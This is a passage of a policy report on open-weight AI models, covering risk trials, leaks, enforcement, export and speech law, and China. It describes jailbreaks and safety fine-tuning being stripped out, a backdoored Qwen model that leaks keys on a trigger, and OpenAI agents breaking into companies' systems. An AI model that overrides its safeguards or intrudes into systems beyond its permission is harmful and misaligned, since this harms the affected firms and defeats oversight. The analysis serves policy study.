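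OpenAI faced this question in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the hostile retraining that a team at the company carried out before the release. For biology, the team used tasks related to creating threats and gave the model a web browser. For hacking, it had the model solve security puzzles by writing and running code.

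Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" level in both fields. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other developers' open-weight models and found that it might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, but did not substantially advance them.

This was the right kind of test for an open model, but OpenAI built the model, designed the test and set the passing level, which weakens it as evidence. The model's falling short of o3 is also only mildly reassuring, given how well o3 had done against the virologists. Wallace and colleagues measured what the model could do by itself, which may be quite different from how much it would help a person.

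The American government was also testing open-weight models, but mostly for other purposes. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported on several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. This result can help a company choose a model for its customers, but it has little bearing on marginal risk, because people who download a model can remove even strong refusals.

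### The laboratory trial

The largest experiment with real laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to work through tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to work out for themselves which materials and methods to use.

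Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. To succeed on the main measure, a participant had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Four people with AI managed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five people without it (6.6 percent).

So few people succeeded that the trial could not estimate AI's effect precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a success rate about a quarter as high with AI as without it to one 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues had underestimated how hard the work would be for beginners, and planned the trial on the assumption that about 19 percent would succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, had underestimated the difficulty too,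 expecting 12 and 27 percent.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. Among people with models, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the rest, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

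The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and chemicals to use, and beginners could not always tell. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more from a model because they can spot its mistakes and ask better follow-up questions. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists also gained more than students, although the biologists used a less restricted model. If this explanation is right, people with some training may be the greatest concern, and this trial deliberately excluded them.

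The trial is reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate, since both models and people's skill in using them improve. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over its design.

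Like the earlier trials, this one did not test how much risk publishing weights adds. The models ran on their developers' servers, but with the safety filters switched off, which made them more like open models than the versions ordinary customers use. To measure that added risk, researchers would need to compare people using a hosted model with all its safeguards on to people using an equally capable open model with its safeguards removed. At success rates like these, they would also need far more than 153 participants.

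### When ten small increases add up

Even with perfect measurements, comparing each new model only with what is already public can hide a growing risk. Suppose attackers using today's tools succeed in 100 of every 10,000 attempts. A developer then publishes a model that raises that number by 5 percent, to 105, and each later release raises it by another 5 percent. After ten releases, attackers succeed about 163 times, an increase of about 63 percent, yet every developer could honestly say that its own model added only 5 percent to the existing risk.

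NTIA's last condition allows this because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The Romney group's bill and SB 1047 avoided it by excluding other covered models from the comparison.

Defenders of open weights reply that a comparison has to start from what attackers already have. If the tenth model were blocked, attackers would still have the ninth and would succeed about 155 times in every 10,000 attempts. The ban would therefore prevent 8 successful attacks per 10,000 attempts, not 63. A fixed baseline can also produce pointless bans. Once the tenth model is public, a slightly weaker eleventh model might fail the test even though blocking it would make nobody safer.

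The reply is correct about a single release. But a legislature writing a general rule is deciding about all ten releases, so the 63 percent matters if the rule would stop them all. NTIA recognised part of the problem when it wrote that comparing risks in this way does not make it wise to publish an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist. The thresholds it proposed could also catch a gradual build-up of risk if officials kept them fixed while the models improved, but most of the models responsible would already be public by the time the total crossed a threshold.

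Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. At the success rates they observed, the 63 percent increase from all ten releases combined is smaller than a doubling of the odds. A trial of the same size would therefore usually miss the combined effect, and it would have almost no chance of detecting the effect of any single release.

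### Did the evidence change any decisions?

NTIA's recommendation is the clearest case of research influencing American policy on open weights. The agency examined the marginal-risk argument in detail and based its advice on the lack of proof of added risk. Six months later, Commerce Department officials made a similar judgement when they exempted published weights from the AI Diffusion rule. But neither decision was the only one the research could support, because officials who put the burden of proof on developers could have used the same studies to justify a temporary restriction.

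There is less sign that evidence about marginal risk influenced Newsom. His veto message cited none of these trials and did not discuss the risk that open weights add. The shortage of evidence gave him a respectable objection to the bill, but he would probably have vetoed it anyway because he was worried about California's AI industry.

Some observers suspected that companies were using research in the same way. Semafor quoted the technology site Gizmodo, which wrote that OpenAI was under pressure from policymakers and wanted to ease their concerns with its 2024 trial. That is a guess about motives, and OpenAI did publish the footnote that its critics later used against it. The release of gpt-oss is a more mixed case. OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it would publish an open-weight model, months before the worst-case tests were finished, but in July it postponed the release to do more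 safety testing. Wallace and colleagues say only that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". That seems about right, since OpenAI already planned to release an open-weight model but could still have changed its mind.

The evidence most directly affected hosted models. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help someone make a biological weapon. NTIA's evidence had also been inconclusive, but it had recommended leaving open weights alone because nobody had shown that they added enough to the danger. Extra filters also cost a company fairly little and are easy to remove later, whereas NTIA expected a ban on publishing weights to place a heavy burden on everyone who used them.

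Members of Congress do not seem to have waited for scientific evidence either way. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no significant effect, came out in February 2026. Five months later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, House members introduced their "kill switch" bill.

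## Could such a law be enforced once weights are copied or published abroad?

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted the files as a torrent on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent has no central copy to delete, because everyone who downloads the files also passes pieces of them to others. Later that month Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site for sharing code, over a script that fetched the leaked files, but the files kept circulating.

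Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on 6 June, asking how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse. They thought Meta's vetting had been minimal and complained that anyone could now get the model "without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). They also warned that open models, once public, would "always be available to bad actors" (MediaPost, *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release*).

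After the leak, Meta said it would continue its open research (Fortune, 2023), and in July it published the weights of Llama 2 for almost anyone who accepted its licence. Despite their letter, the two senators left open weights out of their licensing framework that September.

The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. An anonymous account uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model Mistral was hosting. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2. He suggested on the model's page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, but didn't demand the model's removal.

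Both files apparently came from people the developer had trusted with them, not from a break-in at its servers. The leaks are strong evidence against letting vetted users download weights, but much weaker evidence against hosting. Mensch said the leaked copy carried a watermark. A watermark can help a developer identify which customer was careless, and the threat of exposure may make others more careful, but it doesn't undo the leak.

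### Stopping a release, its spread and its use

A government that wants to keep people from using a model's weights can feasibly stop the developer from publishing them. It mostly can't stop others from passing them on, and stopping people from running them would require searching private computers.

Preventing publication is the easiest part of enforcement because so few developers are involved. A model covered by the final text of SB 1047 would have cost more than $100 million to train. A regulator would need to watch only the companies that can afford this, and they have offices, bank accounts and executives who could face prison. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to block foreigners from using two hosted models, the company had switched both off for everyone by midnight, according to the R Street Institute. An order not to publish weights would be even simpler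 to obey.

Enforcement becomes harder as training takes less computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched two years later with an eighth as many, well below the threshold in most of the American bills. A legislature could lower the threshold or replace it with a test of capability, but either way the regulator would have more developers to watch, including some it had never heard of.

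A national law also can't bind developers in other countries. The day after the order to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence, the legal site Lawfare reported. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, American government evaluators later judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. They put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier. By those estimates, a law that made every American developer host its best models would have kept similar capabilities out of public hands for six to eight months. That is enough time to fix many software flaws, but much too little to prepare for a new kind of biological attack.

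Foreign governments may come to want similar limits. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* that if models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos are considered risky, China won't want them to be open either. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls that made some users fear losing access to Chinese models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the proposal as Beijing making clear that it could cut off access, not as a decision to do so.

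Once a developer has published its weights, the government has to deal with everyone who has a copy. It could order Hugging Face to remove the files, and most people would then stop coming across them. But people could still pass copies directly to each other, since even the larger gpt-oss model fits on a cheap memory stick. By July 2026 American officials were conceding that they could not realistically remove or block models people had already downloaded to their own machines, according to Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce*.

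Film studios won an order forbidding a website to distribute a short program that unlocked DVDs, and a federal appeals court upheld it in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The program, a much smaller file than a model's weights, still remained easy to find, and people even printed it on T-shirts.

Preventing people from running a model they already have is harder still. Someone running a model at home sends nothing to a host, so the police would have to search the computer to find it. Larger models are harder to hide. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so it needs at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few individuals own that much hardware, but anyone can rent it by the hour. People who want to control published models therefore tend to focus on the companies that rent it out.

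### Chokepoints

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of their weights when they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints", meaning places that many users have to pass through. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly argues that the firms providing access to a model are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. The main candidates are cloud companies, sites that distribute models, and businesses that use them.

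A cloud company that sells access to an open-weight model can police its customers much as the original developer could. Some people in Washington wanted to go further in 2026 and make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. But many cloud companies also rent out bare machines, and they usually can't see what a customer is running on them and may not know who the customer is. The R Street Institute points out that opening an account with an AI service takes little more than an email address, and that users can disguise their location with a commercial VPN.

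Repositories such as Hugging Face can delete a banned file, but people will upload altered versions. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia recommend cryptographic signatures, which confirm that a file is exactly what its developer published. A signature stops matching if anyone changes a single weight, so it can show a business that it has the real model, but it can't show Hugging Face that a stranger's upload is not an altered copy of a banned one. Microsoft and Nvidia add that no amount of testing a model's behaviour will establish what the file is.

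Even if Hugging Face could trace every file, the government would still have to decide which models derived from a banned one to ban too. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks what a ban on Chinese models would mean for an American company that runs one on its own servers, a start-up that has improved one, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

Businesses are the easiest of these groups to regulate, since most want to obey the law. They also have their own reasons to be careful. The security company ProjectDiscovery built a version of Alibaba's Qwen model that leaked a software project's passwords and keys in response to a hidden trigger, and warned that companies using such a model would almost certainly not notice. Rules on checking and monitoring models would protect businesses from accidents and sabotage but do little to protect the public from someone who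 wants a dangerous model.

The main objection to relying on chokepoints is that determined attackers would avoid all of them. They could get the weights from a torrent or an acquaintance, run them on their own hardware or on machines rented under a false name, and never deal with a law-abiding business. Just Security similarly describes export controls on open models as likely to be "porous and ineffective".

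How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Fake sexual images do more damage the more people make them, so a rule that makes the tools harder to find would prevent some of the harm even if skilled users got around it. A biological attack might need only one group with one copy. Chokepoints are therefore least useful against the mass-casualty attacks that the lawmakers behind the bills most wanted to prevent.

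### Why export rules don't cover published weights

The United States already controls exports of sensitive technology, but these controls generally don't apply to anything public. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts unclassified technology or software once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, for example by posting it on a public website.

The AI Diffusion rule exempted published weights, but WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) pointed out that some open-weight models might not qualify, because their licences restrict what people may do with them. Uploading a model's weights under a permissive licence does take them outside the export rules.

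Export law also fits hosted models poorly, because their users never receive the weights. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that giving a foreigner access to a hosted model counts as an export. Existing law is clearest when a developer privately sends its weights abroad, but neither side in the structured access debate is very interested in that case.

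In principle, the department could change this without Congress. The regulation has two exceptions for published material, one for certain encryption software and the other for files that can go straight into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun. The gun files stay under export control even after someone posts them on the internet. If the department wrote a similar exception for frontier model weights, a developer would need a licence to put them on a public website. This would come close to a structured access mandate, though it would probably be challenged in court immediately.

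Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in 2026 that sanctions over Chinese models were "on the table", but sanctions law has a comparable gap. The Berman Amendment excludes "informational materials" from the president's emergency economic powers, and it is unsettled whether model weights qualify.

### The First Amendment question

Congress could write a new law to fill these gaps, but it would have to respect the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The most relevant precedent is *Bernstein v. United States*. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it, but the State Department refused him a licence. He sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed with him that source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, can be protected speech.

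The panel also held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a government order that prevents speech in advance, which American courts rarely allow. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the full court never ruled, so the opinion is not binding. Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that other courts adopted its reasoning anyway. The court in the DVD case accepted that code could be speech, but upheld the order because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

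Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks weights have a much weaker claim to protection than source code. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but even an expert can't read billions of numbers. Weights mainly control what a computer does. He accepts that people may have a right to use AI models, but most already use them without having the weights. He also accepts that publishing weights as a protest would be expression, although the government could still restrict it for an important reason unrelated to the message.

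This argument seems right about most downloads, but it's less convincing for research on the weights themselves, because scientists share what they are studying by publishing the weights. Rozenshtein replies that scientific data may deserve protection but that weights are mainly used to run the model. A court might still want an exemption for researchers.

Others think the government would face a much stricter test. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expression, made from expression, and so have a claim to be "pure speech". If courts agreed, the government would have to show that its law was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Preventing mass-casualty attacks would surely be compelling, so the dispute would be over whether the law covered too many harmless models. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, calls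 the constitutional case against SB 1047 "quite weak", a view all its writers shared even though they disagreed about whether the bill was good policy.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it still unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court described what these might look like in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a ban in place, and bear the burden of proof there.

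By this standard, the Romney group's bill looks vulnerable because it gave a federal office up to 90 days for a review and sent appeals to the Secretary of Commerce rather than a judge. The October 2026 bill looks safer because it would require the Commerce Department to ask a judge before blocking a model. The First Amendment is more likely to affect how Congress designs a mandate than to rule one out. It also had no direct part in the failures so far, since no proposal got far enough for a court to review.

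### Publishing models that know less

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. If developers could prevent this, or leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, there would be less need to keep the weights private.

Some researchers have tried to build tamper-resistant models, whose safeguards are meant to survive further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes a method that simulates attacks during training, so that the model learns to stay unhelpful on dangerous subjects even after someone fine-tunes it. In tests, the model withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) showed that small changes to the attack could defeat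 the same kind of safeguard. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan considers such designs promising but flawed, and warns that without substantial progress each new release is an "uncontrolled experiment on the public".

Filtering the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents that might contain dangerous biology, then used a model to select which of them to remove. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, while their other abilities barely declined. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

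O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models resisted this far better than models with other safeguards. Even so, training on all 300 million tokens takes only about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token, and a single modern AI chip can do that in less than a day. An attacker would probably have more trouble finding that much dangerous text than paying for the computing.

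The filtered models' biggest weakness was that they could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. An attacker can supply some of what the filter removed by adding the right papers to the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine. The models were also far smaller than frontier models, which may be able to work out missing facts from related ones. In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), filtering had a smaller effect, removing about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

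Black and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering on Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model whose developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Fine-tuning the model on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans restored some of the missing ability. The data left out of specialised models like this may be easy to find in public databases.

Filtering training data is also much less useful against hacking. A model needs to understand software flaws to write secure code, so removing everything useful to attackers would make it a worse programmer. Filtering can therefore weaken the argument for a mandate to prevent biological weapons, but it does little to weaken the argument for one to prevent cyberattacks. OpenAI filtered some dangerous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, but no law required it to. A legislature could make filtering a condition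 of publishing weights. Regulators would have to check compliance before release, as with a structured access mandate, but developers could still publish.

### How far enforcement explains the failures

Most of the proposals were enforceable because they would have applied to a developer before it published anything. These included Blumenthal and Hawley's licence, the Romney group's proposed power to block releases and New York's original ban on unreasonably risky deployment. The main exception was the shutdown duty in early drafts of SB 1047, which the legislature narrowed well before Newsom vetoed the bill. His veto message did not claim that the final bill would be unenforceable.

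The objection that weights could be published abroad was also weaker when legislators first considered these ideas. In mid-2024 the leading developer of open-weight models was Meta, an American company that could not have ignored an American law. Its largest model at the time, Llama 3.1, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That was below the threshold in the federal bills and SB 1047, so a mandate passed that year would have applied only to future models.

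By the summer of 2026 several of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, and American businesses had already downloaded them. Congress could still have stopped American developers from publishing new frontier weights, but it could no longer have kept comparable models out of circulation for more than a few months. The difficulty of enforcement is a good explanation for why officials backed away that summer from banning models already in use, but not for why the proposals of 2023 and 2024 failed.

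## How did competition with China change the debate?

Before 2025, members of Congress who worried about China mostly wanted more control over American AI models, including their export. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a strong model, in January 2025, the same worry became an argument for publishing more American models. If people can freely download a Chinese model, a law that keeps American ones on their developers' servers may only change whose model they use. This argument influenced federal policy in 2025 and 2026, but it came too late to explain why the earlier proposals failed.

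### China as a reason for restriction

In December 2023, the House Select Committee on China recommended that Congress make the Biden administration "quickly establish general controls" on AI exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Bipartisan Bill Could Expand BIS Export Control Authority for AI* (2024). On 8 May 2024, Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bipartisan ENFORCE Act, which would have let the Commerce Department require a licence to export AI systems that posed a serious risk to national security. McCaul complained that the department could stop shipments of advanced chips to China but had no clear authority over AI systems.

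McCaul and the bill's critics disagreed about whether it covered open weights. He told his committee that the department could control closed systems without "affecting open-source models", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). The day before the committee voted, the ACLU (2024) and three other civil liberties and technology groups warned that the department could use the bill to "effectively ban online publication" of AI systems. They expected publication to count as an export, since anyone abroad could download the file, and doubted that the exemption for published software covered models with restrictive licences. They asked Congress to make the department extend that exemption to open models.

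The groups had good reason to worry, because the definition they quoted depended on what a system could do and listed dangers such as biological weapons and hacking only as examples. McCaul's assurance therefore held only as long as the department chose to keep exempting published material. If it had stopped, the bill could have worked much like a structured access mandate for any model the definition covered.

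The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3, more formal support than any of the federal bills on frontier models had received. AIP's *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act* lists that vote as the last action on the bill, which lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025.

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had turned an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a chatbot for military use. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not enforce it. The case is weak evidence that Llama helped the Chinese military much. The researchers had retrained a fairly small model on about 100,000 military dialogues, and did not explain how they had tested it or whether anyone was using it. Chinese developers had also published comparable models by then. Meta replied that a single outdated American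 model was irrelevant given how much China was spending on AI. On 4 November, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

Senator Hawley went further than McCaul with a bill he introduced on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. It would have banned imports of AI technology from China, exports of it to China and joint research, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Much of the public reaction was about whether Americans might be punished for downloading DeepSeek's model. The export ban could have mattered more for American developers, because on a broad reading it would have stopped them from publishing weights at all. In 2026 officials considered restrictions on Chinese models, which the Atlantic Council described as an echo of Hawley's proposal.

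### What changed after R1

DeepSeek published R1's weights under a permissive licence on 20 January 2025. The model rivalled those of OpenAI and Google but reportedly cost far less to build, according to The Independent's *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025). A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a single day.

HS Today's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion* reported that in April the House Select Committee on China estimated the American lead in AI was probably about three months, not the often cited 18. The committee wanted to expand export controls, but CyberScoop noted that it also told the government to prepare in case those controls failed.

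R1 made one argument against structured access mandates much more concrete. If American developers can't publish strong models, a hospital that wants to run one on its own machines may choose a Chinese one, and so may a criminal. The mandate would then leave the dangerous capability available and push legitimate users towards models whose developers answer to the Chinese government. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argued in August 2026 that restricting American open-weight releases would redirect users to Chinese models and probably do nothing to slow China's progress.

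The Trump administration adopted similar reasoning in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It wrote that open models had "geostrategic value" because they might become global standards in some areas of business and research (quoted in Rogin and Frankel, *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*). Under the plan, each developer would decide whether to publish its weights, and the government would create a supportive environment for those that did.

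Two weeks later OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Sam Altman told CNBC that OpenAI released them partly because the world would otherwise have built mostly on Chinese open models. Days after R1's release, he had written that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to publish a model.

### Would a mandate really hand users to China?

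One incident in July 2026 supports the argument. Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by an AI agent, which turned out to involve agents from OpenAI. It asked leading hosted models to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests. According to the Manhattan Institute, Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model run on its own servers. A mandate that left no comparable American model to download would leave more legitimate users relying on Chinese models when hosted ones refuse their requests.

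The argument also applies outside the United States. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, a government-funded model that was Japan's largest when it launched in March 2026, was built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. A country without its own frontier developer has to start from someone else's model, and American law can affect which models are available.

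But Chinese models became popular while American developers were free to publish whatever they liked. The Manhattan Institute blames irregular American releases, which are hard for businesses to plan around. American licences are also more restrictive. Among models with more than 20 billion weights, 81 percent of Chinese releases carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29 percent of American releases. A mandate might speed up the loss of users to Chinese models, but it would not be the original cause.

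Most of the American bills would also have left current American open-weight models unrestricted. Reflection AI, an American start-up, published Beam in early October 2026. It has 501 billion weights but uses only 23 billion for each request, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). By the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, Beam would have needed about 725 trillion tokens of training text to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, more than 50 times the leaked figure for GPT-4. It could therefore have stayed on Hugging Face under a mandate with that threshold. The argument is much stronger against a lower threshold, or against a fixed one after open-weight models have grown much larger.

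A legislature could also tie the threshold to what people can already download. The AI Diffusion rule did something similar by exempting closed models weaker than the best open one. Under such a threshold, American developers could openly release models as strong as any published Chinese model but would have to host anything stronger. This would reduce the risk of losing users to Chinese models, though developers could never take the lead with an open release. Another problem is that each stronger Chinese release would raise the threshold and permit a stronger American one.

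How much time a mandate would gain depends partly on how well Chinese developers can progress without American models. The Manhattan Institute reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the best Chinese open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on hacking tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months in 2025. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, American companies could widen the gap by making their hosted models harder to copy through distillation.

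Hosting a model does not prevent distillation, because customers still see its answers. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced new defences in October 2026 and said they had reduced by 90 to 99 percent the amount of its models' reasoning that others could extract. That is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure how much the defences slow Chinese developers.

### How widely do people use Chinese models?

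American politicians often cite usage figures as evidence that the United States is losing the open-weight market. The best-known figures come from services that happen to publish their data. Hugging Face counts downloads, while OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway route customers' requests to many different models and count the tokens those models process. The table uses figures from the Manhattan Institute, Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), and Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*.

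| Source of data | Period | Finding | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% of downloads were of Chinese open-weight models and 36.5% of American ones | People may download a model and never use it |
| OpenRouter, all customers | April 2026 | Chinese labs handled more than 45% of weekly tokens | Misses customers who buy directly from a developer |
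| OpenRouter, American requests | August 2026 | 60% of tokens went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese | Misses models that companies run themselves |
| Vercel's AI Gateway | 25 August 2026 | 54% of tokens went to open-weight models | Covers one day and includes American open-weight models |

OpenRouter's figures could overstate or understate a model's use across the whole market. Its customers shop around among models, so the figures probably exaggerate the popularity of cheap ones. Uren notes that they also omit everyone who runs an open-weight model on private machines, and the House committees warned that router data could therefore "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models.

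A large share of tokens can also mean a small share of spending. The House committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. At that price difference, Chinese models would account for less than 5 percent of spending even if they handled 60 percent of all tokens. Token share is still a better measure than spending of how much people depend on a model, but it is a poor measure of how much revenue American companies have lost.

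Counting the companies that use Chinese models can mislead too. Airbnb became a standard example because its customer service agent runs on Qwen, but the company said its AI work ran overwhelmingly on American models and it used its few Chinese ones only through approved American providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. The figures do show that many developers now treat Chinese models as normal options, which was much less common when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Chinese open-weight models handled only 1.2 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024, according to the Manhattan Institute.

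### Kimi K3 and the testing exemption

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of about a dozen tests. Rogin and Frankel reported that this was three points behind the best closed American model at the time. K3 was well behind leading Western models on cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build it.

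K3 strengthened both sides of the argument in Washington. *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials had already been considering restrictions on Chinese models, including a supply-chain risk label that would limit their use by government contractors. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the White House preferred banning particular models to banning all of them, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models. Opponents of a ban, including the signatories of the July letter on open weights, feared it would hurt American companies that relied on open models. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee on China, told Rogin and Frankel that the United States had to lead on open source.

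The administration set up voluntary safety tests for advanced models under an executive order that President Trump signed in June. The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* reported that officials told developers on 4 August that open-weight models would not go through these tests. The administration did not publish the rules, so descriptions of the exemption vary. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* emphasised Chinese models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reported that American open-weight models were exempt but might face review later if their capabilities jumped. These accounts are compatible if the exemption covers all open-weight models for now.

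Under the exemption, the government would not routinely examine open-weight models before release, when a warning would be most useful. Officials could still get some warning from closed models, as NTIA had recommended in 2024. The exemption did not change what developers could legally publish, since the tests were voluntary.

Competition with China was probably one reason for the exemption, but the evidence is indirect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said around the same time that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He also said any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours, an objection that applies equally to closed models.

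On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators cited competition with China as a reason for regulation. They urged Trump to work with Congress on a law that would permanently require testing of the most advanced American models. They feared that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" would make Chinese models look cheaper, easier to get and more predictable. A clear testing law might deter customers less than sudden government orders, but it would still delay American releases if companies had to wait for the results.

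### Restricting Chinese models and promoting American ones

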